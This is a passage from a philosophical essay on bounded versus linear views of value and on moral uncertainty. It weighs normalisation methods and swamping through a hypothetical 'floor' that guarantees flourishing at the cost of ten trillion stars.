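We have so far assumed that every star is either empty or put to good use. A large civilisation will probably contain some suffering, and a bounded view needs a rule for combining it with the good. The joint method subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the curve to the result. The separate method applies one curve to all the good and another to all the bad, then adds the two results.

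Under the low limit, one good star system is worth 0.8. Suppose that one star system of torment on its own is worth −0.8, and compare a future of ten good systems and one of torment with a future of only five good systems. The joint method gives *v*(9) for the larger future and *v*(5) for the smaller, so the larger one is very slightly better. The separate method gives the larger future almost 1 for its goods and −0.8 for its bads, a total of about 0.2, so the smaller one, at 0.9997, is much better.

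Moorhouse and MacAskill consider what the separate method implies for a civilisation that has spread to all 10²² stars, in which one part in 10²² is bad, the equivalent of a single star system. The same fraction of the world's wealth, about 400 trillion dollars, would be four millionths of a cent. If common-sense utopia is at least halfway to the upper limit, and bads count as heavily as goods, that one bad system cancels at least half of the value the civilisation could achieve. With the figures above, it cancels 80%.

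A rule against atrocities then becomes enormously valuable. If there is a one in a thousand chance that someone will build a star system of torment, preventing it is worth 0.0008, while the billionth of the stars needed for enforcement is worth almost nothing. Even if enforcement used up all but thirteen of the reachable stars, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of one such atrocity by two in a billion. On a linear view, giving up that many stars for so small a reduction in risk would never be worthwhile.

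The choice of method also affects whether carve-outs are enough. Suppose again that one person in a thousand uses their share of the universe for torture. On the joint method, the other 999 shares easily outweigh the bad one, and the future is nearly perfect. On the separate method, the torture alone reaches the lower limit, and the future is worth about as much as extinction. Someone who finds the joint method's result monstrous has a reason to want a universal ban on torture, even if they care very little about how many stars anyone fills.

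However, if badness has a low limit too, a ban has to be nearly perfect to achieve much. It is hard to accept that reducing the torment from ten trillion star systems to one trillion gains practically nothing, but both amounts are already close to the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that near such a limit, the separate method could justify adding any amount of further suffering for a little more happiness.

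*Beyond Existential Risk* gives another argument against a lower limit on value. In its example, our solar system is about to be filled with beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. A new technology might end civilisation painlessly before this begins, but if it fails there will be ten times as many victims. It seems reasonable to use the technology only if the chance of failure is below about one in ten, which treats the larger hell as ten times as bad. The same reasoning applies to a hell of any size, so badness appears to have no limit. Without a limit, a ban that stops nine-tenths of the torment is worth nine-tenths as much as a perfect ban, and a future with even a few star systems of torment is worse than extinction.

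### Objections to a low limit

If we cap the value of the difference we make, we can prefer an option that is worse for the world by a minimal standard, stochastic dominance. Option B stochastically dominates option A if B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach at least one. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) uses a coin toss to show how caring about making a difference oneself can conflict with this standard. The table gives the goodness of the whole world in each case, where *x* is some positive amount.

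| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

Option A leads to 10 or 20, depending on a fair coin toss. Option B leads to 10 or 20 + *x*, where *x* is positive, so B dominates. But A makes a difference of 10 either way, while B makes no difference on heads and a large one on tails. Greaves and colleagues show that a person who dislikes risk in the difference they make will choose A if *x* is small enough. An upper limit on the value of that difference makes this worse. On the exponential curve with *k* = 10, A is worth 0.63, while B can never be worth more than 0.5 because half the time it does nothing. A person who values differences this way will therefore prefer A even if B would fill a trillion galaxies with happy people on tails.

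Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences are not purely benevolent, since benevolence aims at a better world. They add that a group of people with these preferences can defeat its own purposes. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe project that saves slightly fewer than two lives and a risky one that saves either four or none, and exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If both choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives in total. If both dislike the risk of making no difference enough to choose the safe project, they save fewer than four.

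Defenders of a limit can reply that the donors' problem disappears if both donors care about the difference they make together. A limit on the difference that all of humanity makes therefore avoids the problem within humanity, though it could come back between civilisations. Defenders could also say that benevolence is not the only proper motive, and that people may want their own lives, or humanity's history, to have meaning. That seems a weak reason for giving up a better world, and it has little to do with floors, which people want in order to protect someone.

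*Better difference-making views*, an online essay that defends views of this kind, offers a more technical fix, which is to sort each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. It then no longer matters which outcome goes with heads and which with tails. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 or 10, A gives 10 or 20, and B gives 10 or 20 + *x*. When the worst outcomes are compared with each other and the best with each other, A makes a difference of 10 in both positions, while B makes a difference of 10 in one and 10 + *x* in the other, so B wins. More generally, a dominant option never does worse than its rival in any position after sorting. The drawback is that the "difference" is no longer what humanity changes in any possible state of the world.

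Accepting dominance may lead back towards the linear view. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that if people are uncertain enough about how good the world will be independently of their choice, dominance alone supports many of the options that maximise expected value. We are extremely uncertain about how much value the rest of the universe contains, so an option that adds more value on average may dominate, whatever limit someone puts on humanity's own contribution.

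The joint method has a separate problem, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. A future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to balance them exactly is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding one star system of common-sense utopia shifts the balance by only that star system, but on the low limit it raises the value from 0 to 0.8. Intuitively, such a small addition could not turn a worthless future into a great one.

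A variable-value view multiplies average welfare by a bounded function of population size. It avoids the jump because one star hardly changes either factor. But such a view has to ignore the rest of the universe, because otherwise it converges with critical-level utilitarianism when the background population is large. It therefore still has the problem with stochastic dominance.

The last objection is that some of these views favour human extinction. Suppose good has a low limit and bad has none. The worst future humanity could produce, with 10²² star systems full of suffering, would then be about 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. *Beyond Existential Risk* calculates that a chance of more than one in 10²² of such a future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. A permanent ban on atrocities would lower that chance, but no one could honestly claim that a ban was reliable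 to one part in 10²². Ending civilisation would therefore still be better under the view that makes the ban most valuable.

Defenders can point out that if humanity vanished, an alien civilisation might settle our part of the universe and be more likely to create suffering, a possibility that Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge. They can also say that causing extinction would be wrong even if extinction were better, or accept a lower limit and its strange consequences. Each reply preserves part of the view, but the simple and attractive idea that a good life around one star is nearly as good as any future could be now needs a lot of support.

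### Are all good futures nearly equal?

Some people argue that if the limit is low enough for almost any surviving civilisation to get close to it, all good futures are nearly equal in value, and the only thing worth doing for the long term is to prevent extinction and similar catastrophes. The number of stars given up for a floor would then be irrelevant, and so would most other details of how the future goes.

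*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a choice whose answer depends on the limit. In it, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But the government would also entrench authoritarian control for ever and make civilisation 5% less valuable. Suppose the civilisation loses that 5% by using each star less well, so that the curve applies to the loss. On a linear view, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. With *k* at 10²², it is 0.99 without and 0.97 with. Only the low limit favours the government, because the 5% loss then has no effect on value, while the lower risk of extinction still raises it.

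The paper first replies that the limit has to be low enough for most futures to get near it, but high enough that the world is not already near it, since otherwise survival would add little. Only a fairly narrow range of limits meets both conditions. Counting only what happens from now on would ease the second condition, but it would make the view depend on an arbitrary starting date. A limit on the value of the whole universe gives no support if the background is large, because a bounded view then ranks options much as a linear view does, though it gives more weight to losses than to gains.

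Even if the limit is in the right range, good futures are nearly equal in value only if they contain almost nothing bad. This is doubtful because different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If the limit is low, one well-run region would be enough to achieve nearly all the possible good, so it wouldn't matter if other groups wasted their stars. But if some groups create suffering, and there is no limit to how bad suffering can be, the future could be anywhere from excellent to almost as bad as possible, depending on how much space those groups hold. The terms for dividing the stars would then matter far more than how many stars people gave up, and a rule that binds every region could be worth more than all the galaxies given up to get it.

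## How can moral views that measure value differently be put on one scale?

A floor that uses up a billionth of the future and brings only local benefits is a terrible choice on an unbounded linear view and an excellent one on a view that puts a low limit on value. Few people are certain of either view. The most popular rule for choosing under this uncertainty requires comparing the loss on one view with the gain on the other, and it is far from obvious how to do that.

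### Averaging over moral views

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option on a moral view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is correct. For views that judge options only by their outcomes, this is the expected value. Expected choiceworthiness is the average over all the views a person takes seriously, weighted by credence:

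EC(A) = *c*₁ × CW₁(A) + *c*₂ × CW₂(A) + …

Here *c*₁ is the person's credence in view 1, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that view. The rule is to pick the option with the highest total.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly argue that moral uncertainty deserves the same treatment as any other uncertainty. A bet that pays a dollar if the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is worth ten cents to someone who hasn't worked out the digit, even though the digit cannot vary. So the fact that moral truths cannot vary either is no objection to treating moral uncertainty the same way. They also imagine Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding whether to take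 the risk seriously.

A simpler rule is to follow whichever view one finds most probable, which avoids comparing scales. But what the rule recommends depends on how finely one divides up the views. Suppose someone has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, on which benefits to worse-off people count for more. They would have to do what utilitarianism recommends even if it was wrong according to all 98 versions of prioritarianism. The rule also ignores how much is at stake. In another of the book's examples, Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One of her options is right if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and another is the reverse. A third is slightly wrong either way, but it seems the sensible choice.

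A floor that takes few resources is slightly worse than the alternative on a linear view and much better on a view with a low limit. This makes it look like the same kind of hedge, but the small loss and the large gain are measured on different scales.

### Why the numbers don't line up

The gamble method fixes the value of every future relative to two chosen end points, but it doesn't determine what numbers to give those end points. Multiplying all of a view's numbers by 1,000 leaves its ranking of gambles unchanged, but in an average across views it has the same effect as multiplying the odds on that view by 1,000. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares averaging across views to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

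Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, show how much can depend on the choice of a common unit. If a government could quadruple the population by halving average wellbeing, doing so would be right on total utilitarianism and wrong on average utilitarianism. To weigh the two views, we need to know on which one a mistake would be worse. If we assume that they agree about the value of benefits in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism decides almost every real choice about population, because one person's welfare hardly affects an average over billions. If we assume instead that they agree about a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism decides almost everything. Each result holds even if we have much more credence in the other view.

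MacAskill and colleagues show that matching two moral views' scales at a choice on which they agree can give different exchange rates depending on the choice. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. A utilitarian values each woman's extra years at 9, while a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If both women are 16, saving one of them is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. If both are 64, it is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54. In each case, the two views agree that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so either case could be used to match the scales. But one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

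### Rules for matching the scales

A normalisation is a rule for choosing the units. The simplest is extinction-to-best, which treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on every view. Anyone who averages the views' scores on a scale from 0 (extinction) to 1 (the best feasible future) is already using it.

The worst-to-best method makes the range from the worst to the best possible value the same size for every view. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version that matches the best and worst options within each decision, and compared it to giving every voter an equal vote. If the only options are to adopt a floor or not, and two views disagree, this version puts the same distance between the options on both views, so the person sides with the view they find more probable. Oddly, it then makes no difference whether the floor uses up a billionth of the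 universe or half of it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also show that any rule applied within single decisions can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. They therefore prefer to match scales once, across all the choices a person might face.

Even then, worst-to-best gives some views too much influence. Suppose someone has 1% credence that lying is absolutely forbidden, and otherwise believes in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save their family. If forbidden acts are all about equally bad on the absolutist view, the lie spans that view's entire range from best to worst. It then counts as just as wrong as condemning ten billion people to agony, so they must tell the truth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues calculate that they would have to do so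 even if their credence were only a millionth of 1%.

The paper favours giving each view the same variance, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. The method divides each view's numbers by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, across all the options a person might face. The paper weights these options by the person's prior, the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence, so that the units don't change as the person learns.

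Views with equal credence should have equal influence. A view on which all options are equally good can't affect any choice, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure a view's influence by how far its scores are from all being equal. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. If two options score 3 and 4 on one view, the standard deviation is 0.5, and if they score −4 and 1 on another, it is 2.5, so the second view has five times the influence until we rescale it. Other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules, including one that equalizes the range from worst to best option.

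A second argument comes from voting theory. Suppose we add a small amount of credence to a view and calculate how much the person's choices improve by that view's standards. Variance is the only normalisation that makes this improvement equal for all views when we measure it in the units we use for choosing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance because both arguments support it in the forms they consider most natural. But Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices on every view the person takes seriously.

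MacAskill and colleagues object to any rule that sets a view's scale using only the pattern of its numbers. Suppose one form of utilitarianism counts only humans and another counts all sentient animals, with an animal worth half a human. A world of 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the humans-only view and 500 on the broader one. The obvious way to compare the views is to value the humans at 100 on both. But if the possible worlds are an empty one, one with only the humans and one with everybody, equalizing each view's range from worst to best shrinks the broader view's numbers fivefold relative to the humans-only view's. A person who came to believe that animals matter would then have to cut the value they place on humans to a fifth of what it was. Equalizing the variance has a similar effect.

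The alternative is to match views on the part they share. For example, a person unsure whether future people count could give people alive today the same value under both views. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the view counting future people will then far outweigh the other in almost any choice that affects the long term.

Philosophers also disagree about what would make a match correct. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* reports that MacAskill has compared choiceworthiness to electric charge, whose units are arbitrary even though there are facts about which of two objects has more charge. Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, denies that such independent facts exist. On that account, a comparison is the result of ideal deliberation about what to do in light of one's uncertainty. Others think such comparisons are never possible. Cotton-Barratt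 and colleagues point out that even then, a normalisation could be useful as a fair way of reaching a decision.

### Three views and two plans

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the choice of method matters with an example in which a person divides their credence equally between three utilitarian views. Value is unlimited on the first view, goodness and badness are both limited on the second, and only goodness is limited on the third. The numbers for the two extreme cases, 0.0001 and −10,000, represent a very small value and a very bad one.

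| Outcome | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The person must choose between a safety-focused plan and an upside-focused one.

| Plan | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
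| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

On the view without limits, the upside-focused plan is much better, at 0.6 against 0.05. With limits on both good and bad, the safety-focused plan is somewhat better, at 0.77 against 0.6. If only goodness has a limit, the safety-focused plan is still worth 0.77, but the upside-focused plan is worth −999.3 because of its 10% chance of the worst future.

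Moorhouse and MacAskill also try matching the views in pairs. The view without limits and the view with a limit only on goodness both count suffering in direct proportion to its amount, so they plausibly agree about how bad the worst future is. The two views with a limit on goodness plausibly agree about how good the best future is. Using both comparisons multiplies the numbers in the "no limits" column by 10,000. The table below gives each plan's average score, with extinction set to 0 throughout and the best future on the view with both limits set to 1.

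| Gap that we assume is equal | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to best | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Matching in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

With the extinction-to-best method, the upside-focused plan is worse than extinction by 333 times the value of the best future. With matching in pairs, it is ten times as good as the safety-focused plan. When Moorhouse and MacAskill match the variance, the safety-focused plan comes out slightly ahead.

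They reject the methods that match two extreme outcomes because the size of these outcomes depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this made the best possible future more than a billion times as valuable. Someone using extinction-to-best would have had to shrink the view's numbers to compensate, so the view would have kept less than a billionth of its former weight in a choice about, say, a hospital. It seems absurd that unbounded views should lose almost all their influence because they imply that more is at stake than we had imagined.

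The objection is strongest if a normalisation is supposed to describe how much is really at stake, and weaker if the purpose is to share out influence fairly. A voter with a fixed number of votes to spread over many elections would reasonably use fewer in each after learning that there will be more elections.

Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that on the most plausible methods, variance and matching in pairs, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. The unbounded view should therefore have more influence on choices between good futures. They mention a possible reply, that someone who held an unbounded view and did not yet know what the world was like would want most of their influence in worlds where far more value is possible than in ours. An unbounded view might then deserve very little influence here.

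### A floor on three scales

This illustration uses invented numbers. Someone has credence *c* in a linear view and 1 − *c* in a view with a low limit on value, on which common-sense utopia around one star achieves 0.8 of the maximum. A floor would use up ten trillion stars and have a one-in-four chance of providing a flourishing solar system where there would otherwise be nothing of value.

On the limited view, the floor gains 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the lost stars make practically no difference. On the linear view, the gain is a quarter of one star system out of 10²², which is negligible, and the loss is at most 10⁻⁹. Write *L* for this loss after converting it into the units of the limited view. The floor has the higher expected choiceworthiness if

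(1 − *c*) × 0.2 > *c* × *L*,

which means that the odds on the linear view, *c*/(1 − *c*), must be below 0.2/*L*.

With extinction-to-best, the units are already the same, so *L* is 10⁻⁹ and the floor is worthwhile up to odds of 2 × 10⁸ to 1 in favor of the linear view. A person could therefore be 99.9999995% sure of the linear view and still accept the floor.

Matching the two views' variances requires a prior over outcomes. Suppose it gives extinction a probability of 0.5, common-sense utopia 0.49 and the best feasible future 0.01. On the limited view, the average value is 0.49 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.402 and the average squared value is 0.49 × 0.64 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.3236. The variance is 0.3236 − 0.402² = 0.162, and the standard deviation is 0.402. On the linear view, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing, so the variance is 0.01 − 0.01² = 0.0099 and the standard deviation is 0.0995. Making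 the two standard deviations equal means multiplying the linear view's values by about 4, so the floor is worthwhile up to odds of about 5 × 10⁷ to 1.

The last method matches the value of one flourishing star system, which is 0.8 on the limited view and 10⁻²² on the linear view. To make these equal, we multiply the linear view's numbers by 8 × 10²¹, which makes *L* equal to 8 × 10¹². The floor is then worthwhile only if the odds on the linear view are below about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1, a credence of one in 40 trillion. Counting in star systems gives the same ratio, because the floor gains a quarter of one on the limited view and loses ten trillion on the linear view.

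We could also match the views on something in between, such as a flourishing galaxy of 500 billion stars, which is worth almost exactly 1 on the limited view.

| What the two views agree on | Loss on the linear view, in the limited view's units | Highest odds on the linear view at which the floor is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 10⁻⁹ | 200 million to 1 |
| Variance | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 50 million to 1 |
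| One flourishing galaxy | 20 | 1 to 100 |
| One flourishing star system | 8 × 10¹² | 1 to 40 trillion |

More generally, if both views assign the same value to *N* flourishing star systems, and *N* is more than a handful, then *L* is 10¹³/*N*. Someone who finds the two views equally likely should accept the floor only if *N* is above 5 × 10¹³, which is five times the number of stars the floor uses up. Extinction-to-best sets *N* at 10²², the whole reachable universe. Variance, with the prior above, sets it at about a quarter of that. The loss from the floor stays small on these methods because the unit of the linear view grows with the total at stake, so ten trillion stars remain a tiny part of it. With a fixed local unit, the loss becomes very large.

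Suppose astronomers believed that only 10¹⁴ stars were within reach. The same floor would use a tenth of them, and if we matched the views from extinction to best, it would be worthwhile only up to odds of 2 to 1 on the linear view. If astronomers then discovered that the number was 10²², the acceptable odds would rise to 200 million to 1, although the floor would protect the same people and use the same stars. If we matched the views on one star system instead, the discovery would not change the acceptable odds.

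Normalizing by variance avoids this problem only if the prior is fixed before any evidence comes in, and such a prior has to include universes of other sizes. Suppose it gave a 1% chance to a universe a billion times larger than ours, with the same 1% chance of the best future in it. Most of the variance on the linear view would then come from that possibility, and the floor would be worthwhile in our universe up to odds of about 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1. A prior that gave significant probability to still larger universes would leave the linear view with almost no influence on decisions in ours.

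The probability of the best future in our own universe matters less. If it were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the acceptable odds would fall from 50 million to 1 to about 500,000 to 1. A person with equal credence in the two views would be indifferent to the floor only if that probability were about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Matching the views' worst-to-best ranges gives the same answer as matching their extinction-to-best ranges if, on both views, the worst future is as bad as the best is good. But if the limited view has no lower limit, a universe full of torment is worth about −8 × 10²¹ on it. Matching the worst-to-best ranges then shrinks the limited view's numbers so much that the gain of 0.2 almost disappears. The floor is worthwhile only if the odds on the linear view are below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1, close to the result for a single star system. A unit that grows with the universe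 therefore keeps the floor easy to justify only if it grows much more on the linear view than on the limited one.

### Which unit is more believable?

To judge between units, MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating a moral view as a family of versions that rank all options identically but differ in how much is at stake overall. A person can then spread their credence over these versions instead of looking for the one correct match. Some versions are clearly less plausible than others. For example, it is hard to believe a version of prioritarianism on which an extra year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times as much as it is on utilitarianism.

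Extinction-to-best does badly on this test. In the floor example, it implies that a flourishing solar system is worth 8 × 10²¹ times as much on the limited view as on the linear view. Matching on one star system avoids this, and it fits the way most people come to hold either view, by thinking about ordinary lives and then extending their judgement to larger numbers. But it implies that the best feasible future is worth 8 × 10²¹ times as much on the linear view as on the limited one. The two views disagree by that factor about how the value of the best future compares with that of one solar system, and normalising can move the disagreement between small and large cases but can't remove it. People who trust their judgements about small cases will prefer to put it in the large ones, where the floor seems to sacrifice a great deal of value.

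Someone unsure which method to use might average over the methods too. Suppose they give equal credence to extinction-to-best and to matching on one star system. If they keep the limited view's units fixed, the gain is always 0.2, and the loss is either 10⁻⁹ or 8 × 10¹², which averages 4 × 10¹². The floor is then worthwhile only if the odds on the linear view are below 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1. If they keep the linear view's units fixed, the loss is always 10⁻⁹, and the gain is either 0.2 or 2.5 × 10⁻²³, which averages 0.1. The floor is then worthwhile as long as the odds on the linear view are below 100 million to 1. Averaging over the methods therefore settles the matter only if there is a reason to fix one view's units rather than the other's.

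## Can a small credence in an unbounded view decide everything?

If we match a linear view and a limited view on the value of one flourishing star system, anyone with more than a one-in-40-trillion credence in the linear view must reject a floor that uses up ten trillion stars and brings only local benefits. This holds even if they are almost certain that the linear view is false. Swamping occurs when a view held with very low credence determines the choice in this way, because it assigns far higher stakes than the other views do.

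Swamping can happen without astronomical numbers. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. In one, a person has collapsed in plain sight. Four people live in the other, behind a closed door, and there is a 50% chance they have already escaped. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian view, which favours the closed room because two people on average are inside, and 1% in a view on which abandoning someone in immediate danger is a grave wrong.

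| Option | Utilitarian view (99%) | Duty-based view (1%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the person in sight | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |
| Break down the closed door | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |

The robot helps the person in sight, and with these numbers it would do so at any credence in the duty-based view above about one in 9,000. Szabo and colleagues prove that, under expected choiceworthiness, any credence above zero can be enough to produce this result.

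Yet few people want a rule that ignores stakes. Someone who thinks that eating meat is probably fine, but has a small credence that it is seriously wrong, has a good reason to accept slightly less enjoyable meals. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) describes this sensitivity to stakes and swamping as two aspects of the same thing, since both come from multiplying credence by stakes.

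Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with a median, or with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest scores before averaging. Neither handles the floor well. With only two views, the median is the score on whichever view has more than half the credence, so the stakes no longer matter. With a trimmed mean, a small change in credence can reverse the verdict. If the rule discards the top and bottom 5% of credence, a 4% credence in the linear view has no effect, while a 6% credence leaves enough after trimming to reject the floor.

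### Why large populations favour the total view

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that swamping happens systematically when we rank outcomes containing different numbers of people. Impossibility theorems prove that every view about such rankings has some consequence most people find hard to accept, so Greaves and Ord think any honest inquirer will be uncertain which view is right. They ask how such a person should act if she averages the values the views assign, weighting each view by her credence in it.

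The table lists the main views compared. Its last column gives the effect of adding one person to a huge population, when that person's life is worth living but less happy than average.

| View | What makes an outcome better | Value of adding the person |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The sum of everyone's wellbeing | A fixed gain |
| Average | Average wellbeing | A loss that shrinks towards zero |
| Variable-value | Average wellbeing, multiplied by a function of population size that levels off | Shrinks towards zero |
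| Presentism | The wellbeing of past and present people | Zero |
| Necessitarianism | The wellbeing of people who will exist whatever we choose | Zero |

Greaves and Ord assume only that some exchange rate exists between the views' scales and that it stays the same as the population grows. On the total view, an extra person adds as much to a population of a trillion as to a population of ten, while on the other views any loss from adding the person shrinks toward zero as the population grows. So for any exchange rate, and any credence in the total view above zero, some population is large enough for the total view to determine the choice.

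A person who divides their credence between the total and average views will lean towards the average view when the population is small and follow the total view when it is large. Philosophers designed variable-value views to do the opposite, agreeing with the total view about small populations and with the average view about large ones.

Greaves and Ord find the same pattern in two more practical choices. In one, the present generation can make itself slightly better off by running a small extra risk of extinction. In the other, it can make a sacrifice so that humanity settles other planets. On the total view, the stakes grow without limit as the possible future population grows, while on the views that favour the present generation, they have a fixed upper limit.

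A view could resist only if its objection to a large future also grew without limit. Critical-level views, which subtract a fixed level α from each person's wellbeing, can do this. Suppose someone has 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level view. For a population of *n* people with total wellbeing *W*, these two views together contribute

0.4 × *W* + 0.1 × (*W* − α*n*) = 0.5 × (*W* − (α/5)*n*)

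to the expected value. This is what a 50% credence in a single view with a critical level of α/5 would contribute, and it is this blended view that takes over as populations grow. It agrees with the total view about settling space if the settlers are happier than the blended level. If they would have mediocre lives, or if the person has a lot of credence in very high critical levels, it gives an overwhelming reason to prevent large populations. Leaving ten trillion stars empty would then be a great improvement.

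Greaves and Ord check whether real populations are large enough by considering someone who divides their credence between the total view and a person-affecting view, on which the only people who count are those who already exist or will exist anyway. They put the two views on a common scale by assuming that a benefit to someone alive now has the same value on both.

Suppose humanity will last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million lives, and the lower risk saves 700 million future lives in expectation. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to justify the sacrifice.

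The total view needs much less credence to decide in favor of settling space. Greaves and Ord suppose that if the present generation accepted a 10% lower quality of life for a century, people could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each. Each planet would have a tenth of the Earth's population, living half as well. The gain on the total view is then 100 million times the loss on the person-affecting view.

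The running example involves far more than 100,000 planets. Suppose a floor gives each of the eight billion people now alive as much extra wellbeing as a whole good life. The floor is worth eight billion good lives on the person-affecting view, but it loses at least 10²³ lives on the total view, assuming Bostrom's ten billion people per star. The total view therefore determines the choice for anyone whose credence in it is above about one in 12 trillion.

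Such a person need not reject the floor, because on the total view a tiny rise in the chance of a great future can make up for the lost stars. But when the total view swamps the person-affecting view, the decision depends on whether the guarantee makes a good future more or less likely. The comfort of the people it protects, which is the whole case for the floor on the person-affecting view, becomes almost irrelevant.

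These calculations rely on matching the views on benefits to living people. Greaves and Ord note that if we match the views' ranges or variances instead, swamping is considerably harder to produce and happens only on some versions of those methods.

### Is swamping a reason to stop averaging?

The total view implies that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves and Ord show that averaging forces a similar ranking on people who mostly reject the total view. However low their credence in it, some enormous population of people barely above the blended critical level will rank above the very happy one. Greaves and Ord partly defend this ranking on the grounds that the happy population is modestly better on most rival views, while the enormous one is vastly better on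 the total view. Choosing the enormous one could therefore be reasonable even if the Repugnant Conclusion is false.

Greaves and Ord would reject any method under which a tiny credence that setting cats on fire for fun is good could outweigh near-certainty that it is terrible. They compare this to Pascal's mugging, Bostrom's example in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises any amount of value you name in return. If you name a large enough amount, handing over your wallet maximizes expected value. But expected value also explains why it is sensible for people to insure their homes when they think the chance of ever claiming is well under 1%.

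Greaves and Ord think their extinction and settlement cases are like insurance. In their view, nobody who knows the arguments should have a credence much below 1% in the total view, and its recommendations in these cases overturn only mild preferences. They think the case of the enormous, barely happy population is closer to Pascal's mugging, because any credence above zero in the total view is enough to favor that population. They would change the averaging method only for extreme cases, although they accept that rejecting it altogether is not unreasonable.

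A local floor is an intermediate case. A credence of 1% is not tiny, so refusing the floor to save ten trillion stars is unlike paying the mugger. But most people have a much stronger intuition against denying eight billion people a secure life than against settling space.

MacAskill and colleagues give a more extreme example in *Moral Uncertainty*. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist view that lying is never permissible. If we represent this prohibition by giving every lie a value of minus infinity, Doug must not lie, and that would hold even if his credence in absolutism were a billion times lower.

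One suggestion is that Doug should have no credence in absolutism. MacAskill and colleagues consider that overconfident, since on some readings Kant and the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe were absolutists. A credence of zero would also mean that no evidence could change Doug's mind, even if God told him that absolutism was true. Doug can't accept the result either, because he should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is absolutely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely bad and some of being infinitely good, so the averages are undefined and the method gives no advice.

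MacAskill and colleagues' main reply is that this problem also arises without moral uncertainty. We can't rule out that only churchgoers enter an infinitely good heaven, so decision theory already needs a way to handle such possibilities, and whatever works there will probably work for moral views. They admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution, but they don't think the problem is impossible to solve.

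They add two remedies specific to morality. One treats absolutism as only ranking options, without measuring how much worse one is than another, and combines the rankings by a voting rule. This is hard to extend to the linear view, because that view is entirely about amounts of value.

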